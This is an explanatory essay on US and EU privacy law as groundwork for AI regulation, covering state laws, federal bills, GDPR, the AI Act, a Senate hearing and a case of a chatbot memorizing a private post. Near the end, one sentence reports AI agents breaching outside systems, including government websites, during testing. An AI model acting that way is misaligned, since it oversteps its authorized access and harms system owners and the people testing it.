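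Pugh said businesses feared that lawyers would sue over accidental violations to make money. But in 2024 he found it hard to imagine a federal privacy law without private lawsuits, because they had become part of the compromise. Cory Doctorow, a writer and internet activist, told the same podcast that such lawsuits were essential. He compared them to those under the Americans with Disabilities Act, which private lawyers largely enforce because they can earn money from each violation. Business groups complain about that law for much the same reason.

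Illinois's biometric law offers evidence closer to AI. It lets individuals sue, and in 2021 a judge approved a $650 million settlement of a suit against Facebook over its face-recognition software. But private lawsuits might do less for people whose words ended up in training data. The ADPPA would have sent cases to federal court, and the Supreme Court held in 2021 that people can sue there over a violation of a statute only if they suffered concrete harm. Someone refused a loan could show such harm more easily than someone whose posts were among billions of training documents.

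State attorneys general can also win large settlements. *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and accept an independent auditor to settle claims by 52 attorneys general that it had harmed children. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The case did not rest on a comprehensive privacy law, and most attorneys general cannot run many cases of that size, but it weakens the claim that only private lawsuits can deter a large company.

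### California and Colorado

California passed its privacy law in 2018, and voters strengthened it in 2020 through Proposition 24, which created the state's privacy agency and required it to write rules on automated decisions. The agency finished them in September 2025. They cover software that makes significant decisions without real human involvement, such as decisions on loans, housing, education, jobs and health care. A company must warn people beforehand, explain on request how the software reached its result and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. The rules took effect in January 2026, and companies already using such software have until 1 January 2027 to comply with these duties.

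This is the best American evidence for treating privacy law as groundwork. California could regulate automated decisions without a separate AI statute because it already had a privacy law and an agency with staff and powers. But such rules can shrink. An earlier draft would have let people opt out of having their data used to train decision-making software, but the agency dropped that right after objections from business groups and Governor Gavin Newsom. Like the ADPPA, California's privacy law leaves out publicly available information.

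California's Delete Act also goes further than the voluntary data broker website that the 2014 review proposed. It lets a resident make one request for all registered brokers to delete her data.

Colorado passed a comprehensive privacy law in 2021 and a separate AI law in 2024. The AI law, as enacted, requires developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Companies that use the systems must assess them, and a person who gets an adverse decision can correct wrong data and usually appeal to a human. The right to correct data is standard in privacy law, but Colorado needed a new statute to add the duty to prevent discrimination. Only the attorney general can enforce the AI law.

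Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revise it. In August 2025 they postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026. The terms above are those of 2024 and may have been amended since.

### Federal action in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. He also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. The order singled out Colorado's law, on the theory that a ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to give false answers. It also called for a federal bill to preempt state AI laws, with exceptions for child safety and some other subjects.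 A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the outcome depends on the courts and Congress.

House Republicans formed a working group in February 2025 to work on a new privacy bill and asked for comments. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, answered that any serious law needed provisions on AI harms as well as data minimization, limits on permitted purposes and a universal opt-out. Workforce Bulletin's *One Nation, One Privacy Law* reports that the working group received more than 250 written responses and met more than 170 organizations.

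The result was the SECURE Data Act, which Representative John Joyce of Pennsylvania introduced on 22 April 2026, according to Maynard Nexsen's *The SECURE Data Act*. The bill would require opt-in consent for sensitive data and registration by data brokers. It has no private right of action and leaves enforcement to the FTC and state attorneys general, according to IAPP's *SECURE Data Act*. Osano, a privacy software company, explains that people could opt out of profiling for legally significant decisions only if no human was involved. A lender could apparently avoid the opt-out by having an employee approve each result. The ADPPA's wider definition of an algorithm would have prevented this.

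The SECURE Data Act would preempt any state law that "relates to" its provisions. The Supreme Court has read "relate to" very broadly in other statutes, and in a 1993 railroad case it treated "covering", which is close to the ADPPA's term, as narrower than "relating to". Because the bill contains a right on profiling, a court could well find that California's much fuller rules on automated decisions relate to it and are void. The December order targeted AI laws, but this bill could remove AI rules that a state had built on its privacy law.

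California's privacy agency opposed the SECURE Data Act within a week. According to Security Boulevard's *Hey Rocky, Watch Me Pull a Rabbit Out of My Hat* (2026), the agency's letter objected that the bill would weaken data minimization, undermine the deletion system for brokers and omit both risk assessments and limits on how long companies keep data. EPIC's *America Needs a Strong Privacy Law. The SECURE Data Act Isn't It* called the bill worse than any privacy law the group had evaluated. The main argument for the bill is uniformity. American Action Forum's *Securing Comprehensive Privacy* counts 21 states with comprehensive laws and argues that complying with them all is increasingly expensive. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Congress Keeps Holding Federal Privacy Hearings* reports that a House subcommittee held a privacy hearing on 3 June, but searches found no later action on the bill.

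By autumn, Washington was arguing more about the dangers of advanced AI than about personal data. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* describes a voluntary safety accord between Trump and AI executives, and Republican senators blocking attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. In October, the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The agency can investigate such violations without a privacy statute, much as it could in 2009. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps run a largely voluntary policy towards the industry as a vice chair of the president's new AI task force.

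Democrats did very well in the November elections, which many called a "blue tidal wave," according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). The law firm expects more congressional oversight of AI companies, with inquiries starting early in the new Congress. It advises companies to check their exposure in states with new attorneys general. The SECURE Data Act will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it. Democratic gains make a bill that allows private lawsuits and includes AI rules more likely to get a hearing, but Trump can veto it. Democrats also disagree about preemption. In 2022, when they controlled the House, a bill sponsored by a Democratic committee chairman, Frank Pallone of New Jersey, never reached the floor after the Democratic speaker sided with California.

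## European law and the limits of privacy rules for AI

Wong discussed GDPR, the EU's general privacy law, on her 2019 podcast with Battery Ventures. In a written summary that does not quote her, the host credits the law with a "sea-change" in how people around the world view privacy, partly because companies had to hire staff to oversee their use of data and report to executives. GDPR requires such staff only at public bodies and at companies that monitor people or handle sensitive data on a large scale, which includes most big internet firms. A short search found nothing by Wong on the EU AI Act.

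Europe is the best place to test the idea that privacy law should come before AI regulation, because GDPR took effect in 2018 and the AI Act followed in 2024.

### How the EU's two laws fit together

GDPR applies to personal data whatever technology handles it. An organization needs one of six legal grounds to use the data, such as consent, a contract, or a "legitimate interest" that the person's interests do not override. It has to state its purpose, keep only the data necessary for that purpose, and avoid reusing the data for something incompatible. People can object to some uses and can often have their data erased. They also have a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a fully automated decision that seriously affects them. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The ruling narrows a loophole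 of the kind the SECURE Data Act would leave open.

The AI Act sorts systems by risk. It bans a few uses and requires good training data, measures against bias, and human oversight for high-risk ones such as hiring and credit (University of Michigan, 2024). Since August 2025, it has also required developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, to document those models and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for severe risks, reduce them, and report serious incidents.

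The AI Act leaves GDPR in force, so many companies have to follow both laws, which can conflict. To check whether hiring software rejects too many applicants from an ethnic minority, someone has to know which applicants belong to it, but GDPR tightly restricts data about ethnicity. That restriction could make discrimination harder to detect, so the AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions.

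### One forum post

Suppose in 2006 a woman in Lyon wrote about her treatment for depression on a public forum, under her own name. Twenty years later, a developer copies the forum into its training data. A stranger asks the resulting chatbot about her, and it repeats the post almost word for word.

Models do sometimes reproduce their training data like this. In *Data Privacy and Foundation Models*, a Stanford University policy brief, King and Saade (2026) explain that a model is more likely to memorize text that is unusual or appears late in training. An uncommon name attached to an uncommon story is therefore at particular risk. To show how people lose track of old data, they cite MegaFace, a database of more than 4 million face images that University of Washington researchers built for training recognition software, partly from decades-old pictures on the photo-sharing site Flickr. In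 2019, New York Times reporters traced pictures of some of the children in it to the people who had posted them, many of whom were parents. None of these people had known that the pictures were in the database.

Under GDPR, the woman's post is personal data even though anyone could read it. The developer never asked for her consent, so it would probably claim a legitimate interest, which EU regulators accept as a possible basis for training. It would have to weigh that interest against hers and consider what she could reasonably have expected when she wrote the post. Health data needs a further justification, but the developer could argue that she had plainly made the information public herself.

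Her bigger problem is finding out that her data was copied. A company that doesn't get personal data directly from the person must normally tell them it has the data, but GDPR exempts the company if that would take disproportionate effort. A developer that has copied billions of pages will say that telling everyone would. She may learn of the copying only when the stranger mentions it. She can then object, ask for erasure and complain to the French regulator, which can fine a company up to 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

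The developer can easily erase the post from its files. King and Saade report that the only certain way to remove it from the finished model is to retrain the model without it, which is currently very expensive. The developer could instead filter the chatbot's answers, but it would have to keep her information to recognize and block it. Filters also work much better on identity numbers than on subjects like mental health, which a chatbot can describe in many ways. Even a retrained model might infer the same facts from other pages.

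The AI Act would help her less. The developer's public summary might show that it had used the forum, but not whether it had used her post, and the Act gives her no right to have the post removed. California also requires developers to disclose their training data, but according to King and Saade, their reports have been short and vague because the law lacks specific enforcement provisions. The EU can at least fine developers that ignore its disclosure rule. The AI Act would help her more if an employer used the model to screen her job application, or if a company had scraped her photograph for a face-recognition database, because the Act bans building such databases by indiscriminate scraping.

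In an American state with no comprehensive privacy law, she would have no general right to object or to have the post erased. California's privacy law would not help her much either, because it excludes publicly available information. The FTC can act against broken promises, but the developer never promised her anything. The agency has made companies delete models as well as data for misleading customers about how they would use the data. King and Saade think this remedy is unlikely for scraped posts, though it could apply if a chatbot company reused its customers' conversations in undisclosed ways.

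The difference between the two systems has affected how companies treat users. In 2024 Meta notified European users, but not Americans, that it would train AI on their public posts. That August, X agreed to stop using some Europeans' posts to train its chatbot after Ireland's regulator took it to court. But both companies were dealing with their own users, whom they could easily contact, and GDPR has done less for people like the woman in Lyon.

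### The EU's plans to loosen both laws

In a September 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi, Italy's former prime minister, called for reform of GDPR. Christopher Kuner, a privacy scholar, describes the interest that followed, and his *The Draghi Dilemma* sets out to separate the right way to reform GDPR from the wrong way. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to "simplify" both GDPR and the AI Act. Gizmodo's *Republicans and Europe Agree* presented the proposal as common ground with the Trump administration.

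The Commission wanted GDPR to state that developing AI can be a legitimate interest, and to give people an unconditional right to object to it. That right would help the woman in Lyon if she knew about the training. The Commission also proposed that information should count as personal data only for an organization that can reasonably identify the person. Wong gave Congress much the same answer about IP addresses in 2009. Both have the same weakness, because a company that cannot identify someone may pass the data to one that can. The EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers to reject this change, and in April 2026 King and Saade still called its future uncertain.

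The Commission proposed postponing most of the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems beyond their August 2026 start date. Under the proposal, rules on uses such as hiring and credit could have started as late as December 2027. The EU may have agreed on different terms since.

### The case for starting with privacy

On 11 July 2024, two weeks after the House cancelled its committee session on APRA, Senator Cantwell held a hearing to argue that AI had made a privacy law more urgent. The printed record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Need to Protect Americans' Privacy and the AI Accelerant* (2025), shows that all four witnesses wanted a federal law but disagreed about what should be in it.

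Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute and a former FTC adviser, said that "Data privacy regulation is AI regulation". She argued that writing new rules for AI would cause delay and give the largest companies more influence over the result, when legislators already had tools that would work. She considered data minimization, which does not depend on consent, the most useful of these and would combine it with limits on reusing data. The FTC had already penalized Amazon for keeping children's voice recordings indefinitely, rejecting the company's excuse that the recordings would improve its Alexa software, but Kak did not want to rely on individual cases.

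Cantwell gave an even better example, a nonprofit suicide crisis line that had shared data from its conversations with a for-profit affiliate, which used it to train an AI product. People who text a crisis line don't expect their messages to be used this way. A rule limiting data to the purpose for which people gave it would have covered this case without mentioning AI.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, was more concerned with what companies can infer. Many privacy laws protect sensitive data but not ordinary data, and AI can infer sensitive facts from ordinary data. He cited research that identified postpartum depression from parents' Twitter activity with 83 percent accuracy, and Target's reported ability to tell from shopping habits that a customer was pregnant. Calo wanted the law to treat inferring a sensitive fact like collecting it. He also thought companies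 would use these inferences to charge each customer as much as that customer would pay. In a written question to him, Cantwell noted a finding that Tinder charged American users between $4.99 and $26.99 for the same service, with older people tending to pay more.

Calo overstated how much the lack of a federal privacy law hindered trade with Europe. He told senators that the EU refused to certify American privacy protection as adequate and did not let consumer data flow freely. But since 2023 the EU has accepted the protection offered by American companies that join a data transfer program.

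Udbhav Tiwari of Mozilla called comprehensive privacy legislation "foundational to any AI framework". He expected that without it, companies would compete by gathering as much personal data as they could. He pointed out that Firefox translates web pages on the user's own device, so neither Mozilla nor anyone else receives the text. Some AI features therefore need no central store of personal data, though translating a page is a much smaller job than training a large model.

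Tiwari also wanted companies to get explicit consent before training on personal data. Wong has ties to AI Now and Mozilla, but their testimony is not evidence of her views, and Mozilla's position on consent was quite different from the opt-out she had defended for Google in 2009. Explicit consent would work for a chatbot's customers, but it would in effect ban the use of forum posts that millions of people wrote years ago, because developers could not find most of their authors to ask.

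The best reason to put privacy law first, rather than just include it, is that training is so hard to undo. If a developer can be certain of removing the woman's post only by rebuilding the model, rules that apply before collection are far more useful than a right to complain afterwards. King and Saade also make this argument, calling a federal law with real limits on collection "a necessary foundation".

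Kak also told the senators that AI was so expensive to run that companies would probably fall back on surveillance-based advertising, a prediction that has held up well. By the spring of 2026, according to King and Saade, Meta was using people's conversations with its chatbot to target ads, and OpenAI was testing ads based on the content of a chat. They also found that six large American developers used customers' chats for training by default, and that at least two major chatbots offered no way to opt out. Congress had encountered this business model at Wong's 2009 hearing, but people tell a chatbot far more than they told a weather site.

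### What GDPR has not changed

The same brief contains the most serious evidence against relying on privacy law. King and Saade consider current methods of building large models fundamentally incompatible with data minimization and purpose limits. Developers gather all the data they can and find uses for the model later, while GDPR requires them to choose a purpose first and collect only the data needed for it. Yet King and Saade conclude that no law in Europe or America has significantly changed how developers collect data. If GDPR has not changed this, a similar American law might not either.

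European regulators have investigated developers repeatedly, but they have also accepted that training can be lawful under certain conditions, so "incompatible" is a little too strong in practice. The two researchers still support minimization. They want regulators to make developers remove certain personal data from what they scrape, even where no privacy statute covers it, and to require opt-in consent for training on chats. They also suggest technical methods, such as adding statistical noise to training data to hide individuals, but warn that these can make a model less accurate and still leave it open to attack.

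Kak conceded that countries with comprehensive laws had "major gaps and ambiguities in implementation", and thought the United States could do better by starting later. That is possible, but a statute that says only "necessary and proportionate" would leave American courts with a question European regulators have struggled with for years. A useful law would have to say whether training a general-purpose model is a permitted purpose and whether it covers public posts.

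### Discrimination and small firms

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's senior Republican, supported a national privacy standard but thought APRA reached well beyond privacy. He objected that its rules on algorithms, "under the guise of civil rights", would let officials police speech. He preferred narrow laws against specific harms, such as his Take It Down Act, which targets people who publish fake sexual images of real people and makes platforms remove the images. In a written answer to another senator, Kak said that using someone's personal information to discriminate against them is one of the clearest abuses of data, so a privacy law should prohibit it. She thought such a clause would add to civil rights law rather than replace it.

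Kak is right about the lender who uses a woman's shopping history to turn her down, but her argument does not cover cases like Boston's Street Bump app, where the problem was missing data. Cruz's approach also proved quicker. Congress passed the Take It Down Act in 2025 with no comprehensive privacy law in place, so at least some AI rules can be passed without one. Calo and Kak had both supported the act's aims, though Kak wanted a privacy law alongside it.

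Morgan Reed, who represented small app developers, worried about cost. APRA exempted small businesses, but he feared that an exempt business would also lose the benefit of preemption. In that case, a bike shop in Nevada with customers from Utah, Arizona and California would still have to learn each state's rules before emailing those customers about a tire sale, while its largest competitors followed one federal law. Reed wanted the law to cover small firms but make compliance easier for them.

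Like Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, he was wary of a closed list of permitted uses. He preferred to judge a use by its context and by what customers would reasonably expect, which is close to the White House's "no surprises" idea of 2014. He warned that very demanding rules would favor giant companies that already had their customers' permission.

Kak thought the opposite, that limits on data would weaken the giants because their advantage comes from combining what they collect across many services. Who is right depends on the law. A law that relies mainly on consent would favor Google over a start-up, because Google can ask a billion people with one pop-up. One that bars companies from reusing email or video data to train AI would do the most harm to the company with the most data. Calo suggested lighter duties for small firms, along with practical help like the FTC's past tours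 of technology centers to explain what it expected on data security.

Cruz said the American and European economies were about the same size in 1993 and that the American one had since become nearly 50 percent larger, partly because Washington left the internet alone. GDPR took effect only in 2018, so it can't explain most of that gap.

### Harms that involve no personal data

At the end of the hearing, Cantwell asked about a Russian operation that had used AI to create fake profiles and spread propaganda on X. Calo thought a privacy law could help in some ways, but he considered disinformation a broader problem. He described a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon that briefly moved the stock market. Propagandists do not need anyone's personal data to make such an image.

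European law also leaves a gap around government surveillance, because neither GDPR nor the AI Act covers national security. King and Saade cite Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department in February 2026 as a sign that large models could be used to watch whole populations, and that without specific laws the public depends on developers to prevent it. Wong's account of Google in China suggests that minimization still offers some protection, because a government cannot seize records that a company never kept.

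Privacy law does least to limit what the most capable models can do. A developer could remove every private person's name from its training data and still produce an agent that breaks into networks. Lau and colleagues report that in September 2026 AI companies disclosed new cases of AI agents breaching outside systems, including government websites, during testing. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) describes lawmakers' concern with "frontier models" that could contribute to mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, and warns that too broad a definition would burden fairly harmless models.

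On security risks, Kak argued that nobody can steal data that a company has not collected. Her example was Recall, a Microsoft feature designed to take continual screenshots of a person's computer activity. A security researcher found that malware could easily extract the whole record. A data minimization rule might have stopped Microsoft from announcing Recall, and would generally leave less for an intruder to find. It would not stop the intrusion itself or protect a power station. Kak did not claim that it would, and she also wanted separate rules for the other things AI depends on, such as computing power, and new laws where existing ones fell short.

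The EU had a comprehensive privacy law for six years and still had to write separate rules on severe risks from AI. Under the AI Act, the strictest duties for general-purpose models depend on a model's capabilities, not on whether its training data was personal. The Act presumes those capabilities are high once training has used more than a set amount of computing power.
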